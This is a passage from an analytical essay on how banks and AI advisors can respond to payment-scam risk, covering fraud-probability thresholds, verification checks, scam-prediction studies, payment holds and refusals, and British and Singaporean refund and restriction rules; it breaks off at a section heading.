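*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a bank pays a fixed cost to investigate a suspicious payment and contact the customer, and that a missed fraud costs the full amount. The bank should then treat a payment as fraud when the probability of fraud exceeds the handling cost divided by the amount. With a handling cost of €10, the threshold for a €1,000 transfer is 1%. The formula leaves out the customer's trouble, though the paper says a bank could add it. The rule is sensible if "treat as fraud"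 means a quick phone call, because the threshold is the lowest probability at which a check that is always right is worth its cost. If it means refusing the payment, the rule would make the laptop buyer walk away at 8%, which costs that buyer more on average than paying.

Elkan's example of a card payment counts the customer's annoyance only as a cost to the bank. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudster gains it $20 by preventing further crime, and approving an honest payment earns it 2% of the amount. If the bank must cover fraud losses, these figures imply that it should refuse an $800 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 4%. If the customer bore the loss, the bank would do best to refuse only above about 64%. Reimbursement law can therefore change a bank's advice even when the evidence and the customer's needs stay the same.

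Amazon uses a similar calculation to decide which orders to send to human investigators. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) include the price, the profit margin, the cost of an investigation and "friction", which is the future spending Amazon loses by wrongly investigating a customer, or the price of a coupon to make up for it. They reject the simpler rule of multiplying the price by the probability of fraud, because it would delay almost every expensive order from honest customers. With a 10% profit margin, their formula never sends an order to investigators if the chance of fraud is below 10%, however large the order. Höppner and colleagues' threshold, by contrast, keeps falling as the amount grows. Both rules are rational for the company that uses them, but neither includes what the customer loses by missing a bargain or going without a laptop for a week.

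An AI company loses neither the £800 nor the £150, so its interests are harder to put into numbers. It might fear headlines about a missed scam more than thousands of needless warnings that nobody reports, and so warn too readily. It might also worry that constant warnings would drive users away. In either case, its preferred threshold bears little relation to the buyer's.

Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need only assign probabilities and can leave the decision to others. Defenders of stating the probability side with Jeffrey,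 as does Wilks, who describes a forecaster who gives only yes-or-no forecasts as "usurping the role of the decision makers". Jeffrey's answer works well when a competent person will make the decision, but less well for a buyer who asked the advisor because they didn't know how to decide.

### Choosing the costs

The most direct solution is to ask the buyer, for example, how many honest sellers they would turn down to avoid one scam. An answer of 5 gives a threshold of 1 in 6, or 17%, and an answer of 19 gives 5%. Most people would probably find it easier to say what the laptop costs elsewhere and whether they could cope with losing £800. Asking respects the buyer's values better than any formula chosen in advance, but it takes time, and a bank whose app interrupts millions of payments cannot question every customer.

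A fraudster can also influence the answers by offering a better bargain, which makes walking away look like a bigger loss. If the buyer believes the £800 laptop is really worth £1,400, *B* rises to £600 and the threshold to 43%. An advisor that accepted the buyer's valuation would tolerate more risk as the fake offer looked better. The advisor should itself look up the price of the alternative, and treat an unusually low asking price as a reason to raise *p* as well as *B*.

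Defaults avoid the questions, but they can serve unusual users badly. Wilks illustrates this with an invented set of forecasts in which bad weather follows 30% of the time. Suppose a precaution costs someone 5% of the possible loss. Wilks's figures imply that if they act only on warnings issued at 50% or above, their average cost per decision will be about 10% of that loss. Ignoring the forecasts and always taking the precaution would cost them 5%, and using the probabilities themselves could reduce this to 3.6%. Similarly, a default that suits the typical buyer could be worse than no advice for a pensioner about to send most of their savings.

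Roulston and Smith add that any yes-or-no warning involves an assumption about how people react to false alarms. If false alarms make people less likely to comply, the best threshold is higher than the costs alone imply. Another reason for caution about defaults comes from medicine, where Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its results seemed implausibly far from the probabilities at which they actually treat. Djulbegovic and colleagues suspect that one cause is that the model neglects what patients value.

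The advisor can also make a recommendation and state the assumption behind it. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) argues that setting a threshold is not a purely technical choice, and that the person relying on the system should know about it. *Inductive Risk*, a survey of the debate that Rudner began, lists conditional claims among the possible replies to his argument. The most useful condition to give the buyer is the point at which the advice would change. At 8%, paying and walking away cost the same on average if the laptop costs about £70 more elsewhere. The advisor could write: "Check the seller first. If you can't, pay only if the same laptop would cost you at least £70 more elsewhere and you could cope with losing the £800."

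This wording needs no questions and no hidden default, and a buyer who disagrees with the assumption can see what to do instead. It seems the best of the three approaches for a chatbot, which has room for two sentences. A bank's pop-up may have to use a default, but it could still give the reason, such as "because you would not get this money back". Stating the assumption doesn't make the advice neutral. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) argues that people may be reluctant to go against a recommendation simply because it is one.

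The dispute over costs matters most when the buyer can only pay or walk away. When the risk of a scam is 8% and the £5 check is available, checking is the best choice for any buyer who stands to lose the £800 and would give up more than about £12 by walking away. If a check is really that cheap and catches that many scams, the advisor can recommend it to almost everyone without knowing exactly how much either mistake would cost them.

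## The case for pointing people to a check they can make themselves

On the third view, the advisor should give the buyer a way to check the seller. The buyer can't see where the 8% came from, but can ask to see the laptop running and pay on collection. The advisor might write: "Ask to see it before you pay. If the seller wants a deposit first, or keeps finding reasons why you can't come, don't send anything."

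Advising people to make a check can be right even when the risk score is wrong. In the earlier example, checking was the cheapest choice across a wide range of risks, so a chatbot that guessed 8% when the true figure was 30% would still have been right to recommend it. False alarms also do less harm, because an honest seller can pass the check and still make the sale.

### Nudges and boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish two ways of improving people's decisions without forcing or paying them. A nudge, a term made popular by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, steers people towards one option by changing how the choice is presented. Automatic enrolment in a pension is the standard example, since many people stay enrolled because they do nothing. A boost builds a person's ability to choose and leaves them to decide whether to use it. In a banking app, a nudge might be a large "Cancel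 payment" button above a small "Continue" link, while a boost might show customers how to find out whether a caller really works for the bank.

Some boosts help only in the situation at hand, as when an advisor presents a risk in natural frequencies. Others teach a lasting skill. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a computer tutorial that taught people to convert probabilities into frequencies themselves, which they could still do 15 weeks later. They also suggest telling nudges from boosts by taking the intervention away. If people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge. For an AI advisor, the test is whether people still call the bank back after a suspicious call when the app isn't there to remind them.

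Simple rules, such as "Hang up and call the number on your card", may teach this better than explanations of how fraud works. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe another study in which small business owners improved their finances more after learning rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers, than after a standard accounting course.

Boosts are also harder to misuse than nudges, because they work only if people understand their purpose and cooperate. That matters when the advisor belongs to a bank with its own reasons to discourage a payment. The need for cooperation is also their main weakness. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) points out that a boost is unlikely to work on people who lack the ability or motivation to learn from it.

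### What each check can detect

No single check works for every scam, so the advisor has to choose one that tests the particular claim.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call back on a known number | Someone posing as a bank, official or relative | A dishonest stranger with no independent number |
| Match the account name | An account that belongs to someone other than the named payee | A fraudster who gives the account's real name |
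| See the goods before paying | Goods that don't exist | Stolen or faulty goods |
| Ask a relative | A false story about the family, or pressure the victim hasn't noticed | A convincing fake that the relative also believes |
| Search for the seller elsewhere | Known fake shops | New fake shops and most private sellers |

Calling the bank back works well against a fake bank employee, because the real bank can say whether the call was genuine. The number has to come from a bank card or statement, since fraudsters can fake the number shown on a phone's screen. A chatbot should tell people to use the number on their card or statement instead of supplying one, because it might repeat a number from a fake website. This check is useless for the laptop purchase, because the only number the buyer has is the seller's.

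Confirmation of Payee is a British service that compares the name the payer types with the name on the receiving account and reports a match, a close match or no match. It can expose a fraudster who sends a fake invoice in a builder's name with their own account details. But a fake laptop seller can pass the check by giving the name of the account holder, who may be a "money mule", someone who lets criminals use their account. A match shows whose account will receive the £800 but not whether a laptop will arrive. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud either, because honest people use nicknames and trading names.

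Seeing the laptop in person is the buyer's best check, since a seller who has no laptop can't pass it. Photos and video are much weaker evidence because a fraudster can copy or generate them. The check only protects the buyer if it happens before they send any money, including a deposit to "hold" the laptop.

If a message claims that a grandson is in trouble, calling him or his parents tests the story directly. For the laptop, a relative can give only a second opinion on the same listing. If the relative's judgment is about as good as the average in CommBank's experiment, and they independently share the buyer's bad feeling, the probability of a scam rises from about 13% to only 19%. It may matter more that the seller has not been pressuring the relative.

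Professional fact-checkers practice lateral reading: they look up what others say about a website instead of studying the site itself for signs of dishonesty. Herzog and Hertwig list this habit among the boosts for judging information online.

People often suggest checks without seeing which ones are independent. In the *ScamPilot* experiment (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026), participants advised a simulated person who was getting messages from a supposed grandson called Mark. More than half of their advice (56.8%) encouraged verification, such as asking Mark for the family pet's name, his exact location or a selfie, or calling his father. Only the call to his father is an independent check, because the other answers would come from the possible scammer, who might have found the pet's name on social media. An advisor that just says "verify who this is" may therefore send people to a check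 that the scammer can pass.

### Watching for a prediction to come true

The advisor can also predict what a scammer would say next and let the person see whether the seller says it. It might tell the buyer, "If this is a scam, the seller will probably say that someone else is interested and ask for a deposit today."

A correct prediction of what a suspected scammer will say is stronger evidence of a scam if honest people would rarely say the same thing. Many honest sellers ask for a bank transfer, so predicting that request proves little. Few would refuse a viewing when the buyer offers to travel and pay in cash, so predicting a refusal is a much better test.

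*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) presents ScamGPT-J, a language model trained to write the replies a scammer would send. Only the user sees these predictions, which should resemble the other person's real replies if the chat is a scam and look out of place if it is honest. When volunteers tried the model on their own old chats, its replies fitted 14 of 16 scams and 4 of 14 legitimate conversations. At face value, a fitting reply multiplies the odds of a scam by about three, which would raise the buyer's probability of a scam from 8% to 21%. A reply that didn't fit would lower it to 1.5%. These figures are rough because the sample was tiny and the volunteers already knew which chats were scams.

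In a separate experiment, 78 people judged eight chats, four of them scams. Those without help were right 89.6% of the time. Those who saw predicted replies and a scam score were right 95.2% of the time. They missed 3.0% of the scams, compared with 11.8% without help, and wrongly accused slightly fewer honest people. Most of the improvement came from a fake job offer, which only 64% of people recognised without help. Help raised that share by 23 to 31 percentage points. For the other three scams, people without help were already right at least 94% of the time.

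This experiment tested an ideal version of the system. Tan and colleagues made the predictions by paraphrasing what the other person said next, and set the scores by hand from the right answers, so anyone who followed the score would have been right every time. No group saw the score alone, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions helped.

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of a caller's next words with 90 South Koreans. They listened to a simulated scam call in which the caller claimed to be an investigator at the prosecutors' office and said that criminals had used the listener's bank accounts. The listeners knew only that the call might be real or a scam. A third got no warning, a third got one warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw the predictions throughout the call. All the listeners rated their suspicion from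 1 to 7 after each stage of the call.

| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller says the listener is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

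The three groups differed significantly only in the last two stages, when the people who saw predictions were much more suspicious than those with no warning, but barely more than those who had seen one warning. The predictions also came with an alert tone, the police logo and the words "Warning!! This is a scam call", so listeners may have been reacting to these rather than to the predictions.

Kim and colleagues picked out accurate predictions in advance, which a live system could not do. They also played no genuine calls, so people might have been more suspicious of a real prosecutor too. Neither experiment shows that predictions work better than a plain warning. Still, people can see for themselves whether a prediction was right, which they can't do with a risk score.

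### Teaching people to recognise scams

Teaching people what scams look like can also make them less dependent on the advisor, but it may make them suspicious of everything.

Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, showed 1,000 Kenyans two sets of six text messages, each with four scams and two genuine messages from banks or phone companies. Between the sets, half the participants read common tips, such as watching for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN. The tips helped people recognise 8 percentage points more of the scams, from a base of 69%, but they recognised 7 to 9 points fewer of the genuine messages, from a base of 71%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, though people became more confident in their answers. Paying participants for correct answers made little difference.

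Outside the experiment, where most messages are genuine, the tips would cause more mistakes for each extra scam they helped people recognise. If one message in ten were a scam, the tips would help people recognise 8 more scams per 1,000 messages but make them distrust up to 81 more genuine messages. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Kubilay and colleagues deliberately chose messages that were hard to classify. The extra mistakes also came from genuine messages with features that the tips warned about, so banks could reduce them by writing messages that look less like scams.

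These results support teaching people to check as well as to be suspicious. Someone who distrusts a real message from their bank and deletes it may miss something important, while calling the bank to check takes only a few minutes.

ScamPilot, the system in which participants advised Mark's supposed grandparent, is designed to teach people to recognize scams without making them distrust genuine messages. One language model plays the scammer, another plays the target, and the user advises the target. Hoffman and colleagues assigned 150 people to four groups. One gave advice, one answered quiz questions about the scam, one did both, and a control group read an unrelated conversation. Everyone then judged six new scams and six legitimate chats.

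The paper reports that giving advice and answering questions together raised scam recognition by 8% without significantly reducing recognition of legitimate chats. This is encouraging, but the 8% refers to scores on a scale from −18 to 18, not to the share of scams recognised. The group that did both averaged 10.1 for recognising scams and the control group averaged 9.3, but this difference was not significant on its own. The clearest contrast was between people who only gave advice, who averaged 11.2, and those who only answered questions, who averaged 6.8. In a second test, with less familiar situations, both groups that gave advice did better than the control group, but the overall result was just short of significance under a statistical method better suited to the data.

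Scores on legitimate chats were also a little lower than the control group's 1.4, at 0.3 for people who both answered questions and gave advice, and −2.3 for those who only gave advice. A study of this size could easily miss a real drop in these scores. The group that only answered questions gained the most confidence and was the worst at recognising scams, so confidence is a poor sign that training has worked. Participants took the tests straight after the training, so the results don't show whether any boost lasted.

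### When checking is hard

Some legitimate payments can't wait for a slow check. If the risk of a scam is 8%, a check that catches 90% of scams is worth at most about £58 to the laptop buyer. That has to cover travel and the chance that someone else buys the laptop first, and a long train journey alone could cost more.

The advisor can't exempt urgent payments from checks, because scammers invent emergencies, but it can suggest the fastest check that tests the claim. If a son texts from a new number asking for £500 to repair his car tonight, calling his old number takes a minute. If he doesn't answer, the parent can look up the garage, call it and pay it directly. The laptop buyer could use the platform's secure payment option, which offers some protection without a viewing. In some real emergencies nobody will answer, and the advisor will then have to weigh how bad each mistake would be.

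A check is harder to rely on when the scammer coaches the victim through it. In the Korean script, the caller says that the victim may not discuss the case with anyone and that other voices would make the recording useless as evidence. This stops the victim from asking a relative. The caller also gives his name and department for the victim to write down, which feels like verification but proves nothing. Other scammers may offer a false number to call, or explain in advance why the account name won't match.

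The advisor can warn people that a scammer will try to stop them from checking: "Hang up and call the prosecutors' office on a number you look up yourself. A scammer will tell you not to, or give you a different number." An honest official has little reason to stop someone from calling the office, so an attempt to prevent the call is strong evidence of a scam. Neither ASR nor SCRIPTMIND tested whether this kind of warning would get people to make the call.

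The hardest case is the victim who trusts the scammer more than the bank. Tan and colleagues cite incidents in which bank staff failed to talk customers out of sending money to probable fraudsters. They attribute this partly to anchoring, in which a person's first impression shapes how they read later evidence. They hope that a run of correct predictions would gradually weaken the victim's trust in the scammer. But the people in their experiment were judging conversations between strangers and had no friendship or investment of their own to defend.

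An advisor could ask such a person to say in advance what would change their mind. An investor might agree, for example, that being unable to withdraw all the money would show that the investment was fake. The test has to be demanding, because some fraudsters pay out small withdrawals to win trust. The investor also has to be willing to try it. If they refuse, a chatbot can only repeat its suggestion, but a bank can still hold the payment.

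## The case for delaying or blocking a payment

On the fourth view, a bank that stops a payment to a scammer serves the customer's own aims better than a bank that carries out the instruction. The laptop buyer sends £800 to get a laptop. If the seller has no laptop, the buyer has given the money to a criminal, which they never meant to do.

Wrongly delaying an honest payment is also much easier to undo than letting a fraudulent one through. The bank can send the honest payment the next day, but money that reaches a fraudster is usually gone. In the first year of Britain's compulsory refund scheme, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, according to Frontier Economics.

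### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. John Stuart Mill opposed it in *On Liberty* (1859) but allowed an exception. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back without really infringing their liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice that is not voluntary, for example because the person is deceived or too frightened to think. He rejected hard paternalism, which means overriding a choice that someone makes freely and with an accurate understanding of the risk. He also allowed a brief interruption to find out whether a choice is voluntary, so a bank need not prove that the buyer is deceived before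 it asks questions. Feinberg thought a choice should be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is grave or permanent, which would justify more questions about a £20,000 transfer than about a £20 one.

Mill's bridge example gives the banks only limited support. His bystander knows that the bridge is unsafe. When there is only a danger of harm, Mill thought, others should warn the person and then let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect. A bank with a risk score of 8% knows only that there is a danger. Its defenders can answer that a pause gives it time to warn the buyer, which Mill's bystander lacked, and that many scammers work hard to make people too agitated to reflect. Both answers support delaying the payment until someone has talked to the buyer, but not refusing it for good once a calm buyer has understood the warning.

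### A pause of thirty seconds

The mildest measure only makes people wait. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating app while sharing their screen and talking to a number outside their contacts. They can end the call and the screen sharing with one tap, or wait 30 seconds and carry on. The warning doesn't depend on a risk score, and false alarms should be fairly rare because few people have an honest reason to show their bank account to an unknown caller.

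Such a pause can be worthwhile even if it stops few scams. Suppose that 30 seconds of an honest customer's time is worth 10p and that the pause stops one scam in ten. The pause is then worth imposing on an £800 payment whenever the probability of a scam is above about one in 800. That threshold is about 14 times the scam rate among all Faster Payments, so a bank shouldn't pause every payment.

Evidence that the pause works is thin. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025) announced a British pilot with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, and promised to assess the results before a wider rollout. By December 2025 the company had extended the feature to most major UK banks and begun a US pilot with Cash App, JPMorganChase and others. Google reported that the British pilot had helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them money. It did not say how many people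 had seen the warning, or compare them with people who hadn't, so outsiders can't tell how many would have hung up anyway.

Android has since moved from pauses to blocks. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes safeguards that include ending some calls outright. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in December Android began to stop people from turning on Developer options, a set of advanced settings, during calls with unknown contacts. This is a complete block, but it inconveniences honest users about as little as a block can, because they can hang up and change the setting a minute later.

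### A hold of up to four days

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the minister who announced the plan as saying it would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent".

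The bank needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, explains that this requires more than speculation but less than knowledge. The suspicion must rest on objective facts. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, since people with regular habits sometimes make them too.

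The guidance sets no minimum probability. A flag that is right one time in 124, like the earlier detector's flags on ordinary Faster Payments, would hardly be reasonable grounds by itself. But it could still lead the bank to check the receiving account, and the bank might find that nine strangers had paid the same supposed seller that week.

The bank holds a payment so that it can contact the payer, the police or the other payment firms involved, and it must end the hold as soon as it has its answer. By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the customer needs to do. The FCA wants the explanation to include the grounds for suspicion unless the law forbids it, and expects that customers will probably need to talk to a human. If the delay causes a late-payment fee, the bank must cover it, but it owes nothing for a missed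 opportunity, such as losing the cheap laptop to another buyer.

### Refusing one kind of payment

A refusal does not expire after four days. In December 2023, Santander began asking British customers who were paying by transfer for something on Facebook Marketplace whether they had seen the item in person (Santander, 2023). If they say no, or have seen only a photo or video, the bank refuses the transfer and suggests viewing the item or paying by card or PayPal. If they say yes, the bank warns them and lets them pay. The laptop buyer would get the same question if the seller had advertised on Marketplace.

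Santander's *Over 1,800 customers saved from potential Facebook Marketplace scams* (2024) reports what happened over the next five months. The release gives the number of victims who had changed their answer as 240 in one place and 263 in another, so the table shows a range. The first row counts the remaining victims out of the total of 439.

| What the customer did | Customers | Later reported a scam |
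| --- | --- | --- |
| Said at once that they had seen the item, and paid | 35,588 | 176 to 199 (about 0.5%) |
| Said they had not, then changed the answer and paid | 7,950 | 240 to 263 (about 3%) |
| Said they had not, and did not pay | 1,899 | – |

Of the customers who first said they had not seen the item, 81% later said they had. Some may have gone to see it in the meantime. Santander's head of fraud risk blamed pressure from criminals for the changed answers, and sellers do sometimes tell buyers to lie to the bank. But about 97% of the customers who changed their answer never reported a scam, so most were probably buying from honest sellers and found the rule a nuisance.

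In its headline, the bank counts the 1,899 customers it stopped as saved from "potential" scams. If their sellers were fraudsters as often as the sellers in the second row, only about 60 of these customers escaped a scam, and more than 1,800 gave up or rearranged an honest purchase. At an average loss of £647, the rule would have saved about £20 for each honest buyer it stopped. The true saving could be higher, because many victims never report a scam and the buyers who gave up may have had the more suspicious sellers.

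The laptop buyer should walk away only if the risk is above 16%, so a 3% risk is far too low to justify ending the sale. It is high enough to justify a check, though, and a customer who is able to view the laptop first or pay by card can still buy it. Santander's rule makes most sense as a compulsory check, and it would be much harder to defend if the bank also refused the safer payments.

### Police orders in Singapore

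Singapore has gone furthest by allowing police, since 1 July 2025, to order banks to restrict the accounts of a person who is about to pay a scammer. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), an officer must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money for one or borrow to benefit one, and that the order is necessary to protect the person. Police may issue the order only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed. They can consider what relatives say.

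The order normally goes to all seven of the country's major retail banks, so the person cannot pay through another one. It stops outgoing transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. To get money for food or bills, the person has to apply to the police, who decide case by case. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a total of about six months. The person or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

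Police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). One had ended early because the police judged that the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the maximum time, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved their requests. A member of parliament asked about gentler restrictions, such as transaction limits or letting regular bill payments continue. The minister replied that banks would have to change their systems significantly, and that the government would not make this a priority.

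Twelve orders are very few for a country with 16,821 reported scams in the first half of 2026 (Singapore Police Force, *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, 2026). Victims made the transfers themselves in about 81% of those scams. The police estimate that they and their partners prevented at least S$127 million in losses over the same six months by intervening during scams, so most of the prevention evidently happened without these orders.

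It is debatable whether an order is soft or hard paternalism. By the time the police issue one, they have already told the person about the scam, and the person disagrees. Supporters can argue that someone who still believes a fake fiancé is real doesn't understand what the payment will do, and so is not choosing freely in Feinberg's sense. But this argument can be used to treat any disagreement as proof of deception. To avoid that, the police need evidence that doesn't depend on how the person reacts, such as reports from other victims who paid into the same account.

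The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), which the government introduced on 4 August 2026, would add powers against suspected scammers. An officer could have a service restricted for up to three years if the officer "suspects or has reason to believe" that someone will use it for scams. Officers could also have accounts disabled for 30 days, and extend this once by up to 30 more. They could list conditions, such as a number of transactions within a set period, and have a bank disable every account that meets them. Preventing harm to others is easier to justify than paternalism, but suspicion is a lower standard than reasonable belief, and a rule about transaction patterns will also affect some honest account holders.

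### How refund rules shape a warning

In Britain, a warning can affect whether a victim gets their money back. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent in ignoring a clear warning, reporting the scam late, withholding information about the claim or refusing to involve the police. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* describes such customers as "particularly careless". The exception doesn't apply to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

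The bank therefore has two reasons to show a warning: to prevent a loss and to have evidence if the customer ignores it. Past cases give some cause for concern. Under the earlier voluntary code, Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* described a woman who lost almost £33,000 after calling a number in a text that seemed to come from her bank. The bank refused a refund partly because she had seen specific warnings, although the criminal had explained them away over the phone. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, also considered such warnings in *DRN 5286608*, a case about a Santander customer who had falsely said that she had seen an item and would collect it in person.

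The current wording of the rule also gives banks a reason to exaggerate the risk. As Frontier Economics summarises the rule, the customer must consider clear warnings that the payment is "likely a scam". An honest warning about the laptop would give the risk as about 8 in 100, which is too low to call likely, so a bank that gave this warning could lose the right to refuse a refund.

Few firms have relied on this exception so far. Since October 2024, firms have refused about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and most of the larger ones have refused under 1% or none on this ground. One firm refused 28% of claims by value and 32% by number. The most common reason firms gave for using the exception was that the customer had not supplied information about the claim. A customer who ignores a warning therefore usually still gets a refund, but this depends partly on their bank. Only 24% of consumers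 in a January 2025 survey knew that the refund policy existed, so few can consider it when deciding whether to pay.

### Whether the British measures reduced fraud

The refund rules gave banks more reason to stop scams. The best evidence on the result is the July 2026 evaluation by Frontier Economics, which compared the last nine months of 2023 with the year from October 2024, allowing for the usual summer peak. Losses were about 21% lower in the later period, or £73 million a year, and the share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

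UK Finance found that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict this. But UK Finance counts a case when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim makes the payment. Many of the investment scams in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably began before the rules took effect.

It is harder to show that the rules caused the fall. They applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and Frontier Economics says it cannot be definitive about the size of their effect. Its best evidence is that the firms with the most to lose from the rules improved most. The five firms whose customers received the most fraud relative to the firm's size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. This is consistent with the rules working, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. Some fraud may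 also have moved to international transfers, which the rules don't cover. Losses on those rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025.

On the measured effects alone, the fall in fraud exceeded firms' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rules caused the whole rise in international scams, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the result would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit because fraud would probably have grown without the rules.

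None of these figures isolates the effect of holding payments, because firms introduced holds together with better monitoring, new warnings and specialist teams. One firm that introduced holds along with new detection models, warning screens and customer education lost about half as much as it had forecast, but the forecast may have been too high. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the PSR planned a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026, when it could usefully ask firms for data on holds.

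### Wrongful blocks

Frontier Economics found limited evidence that the extra checks had harmed consumers or businesses. Faster Payments kept growing, the ombudsman received fairly few complaints about delays, and some customers who had complained about the checks later thanked their bank. But firms supplied no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate, so nobody knows how common wrongful holds are. The FCA already expects banks to record why they delayed a payment, for how long, and whether it eventually went through. Publishing those records would allow a much better estimate.

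The individual cases are more worrying. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", and another said a hold on a business account can stop staff from getting paid. A customer reportedly lost access to online banking after a £13 payment. A consumer group described a victim whose account was frozen when she could hardly leave home and depended on online banking. For people like her, losing access to the account could be worse than losing £800.

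Some firms also use age to decide which customers to interrupt. One told Frontier Economics that it focuses on customers who are "not very tech savvy, the elderly with a lot of balance in their account". Older victims do lose more. In Singapore, they made up 14% of victims in the first half of 2026 but had the highest average loss, about S$42,000. But age is a poor predictor of who falls for a scam like the laptop buyer's. Among Santander customers who lost money to Facebook scams in the first nine months of 2023, 19% were aged 18 to 25 and 13% were over 60. The bank can see the size of a payment, so it can give large transfers more attention without treating every older customer as a likely victim.

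A score is also hard to contest. A buyer who hears only "our system has flagged this payment" has no specific claim to answer, so a false alarm goes uncorrected. If the bank says that the receiving account is two weeks old and has taken money from nine strangers, the buyer can reply that the seller runs a repair shop and that a friend collected a laptop there yesterday. Giving reasons does teach criminals something about the system, but a bank can describe the relevant facts of a case without publishing its model.

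### What would justify each measure

The lowest probability that justifies a measure depends on what it costs an honest person and how many scams it stops. If a measure costs an honest payer *c* and stops a share *d* of scams that would each cost *L*, it is worth using when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *dL*).

The table applies this to the £800 payment. Its costs and success rates are assumptions that someone has to choose, as with any threshold.

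| Measure | Cost to an honest buyer | Share of scams stopped | Worth it above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-second pause | 10p | 10% | 0.12% |
| Refused transfer, but card payment allowed | £10 | 90% | 1.4% |
| Hold while the bank talks to the buyer | £20 | 50% | 4.8% |
| Refusal with no other way to pay | £150 | 100% | 16% |

At an 8% risk, the bank could justify every measure except the last. It could justify steering the buyer to a card even when the risk is too low to justify holding the transfer, because a card payment can go through the same day.

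A pause needs no appeal because it ends on its own. If the bank holds a payment, it should give the buyer a reason and a person they can reach the same day, because a complaint that takes weeks can't help with a four-day delay. If the bank refuses a payment, someone needs the authority to reverse that decision. If the buyer has heard the reasons, is not on the phone to the seller and still wants to risk £800, the bank should normally let the payment go through and explain clearly how this could affect a refund. Refusing at that point would be hard paternalism, unless the bank is protecting its own money or other people's.

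The formula does not work for an order like Singapore's. Suppose a month without free use of their accounts costs an honest person the equivalent of £2,000, and the order protects £50,000 in savings. Under the formula, the order would be justified at a probability of about 4%, which means restricting some 25 people who were in no danger for each one who was. The formula does not account for the wrong of taking away someone's control over their own money. For a measure this severe, even a 90% probability seems a low standard, since one in ten of the people restricted would still lose that control by mistake. The order may have to stay in force during an appeal, because the money could be gone within minutes of lifting it. That makes it more important for the appeal to be quick and to go to a judge or another body outside the police.

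People can also agree to a block before any scammer contacts them. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) describes Advanced Protection, a single switch that users can turn on to strengthen defences across several apps. A bank could similarly let customers put a one-day delay on every first payment above £1,000. Turning the delay off should also take a day, or a scammer could talk the customer through it during the call.

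## Do numbers, warnings or offered actions change what people do?

All four views depend on how people respond to advice. A probability, a recommendation or a suggested check helps the laptop buyer only if they act on it. Even when a bank holds a payment, it usually ends up talking to the customer, who may insist on sending the money.

### Three payments, one of them fraudulent

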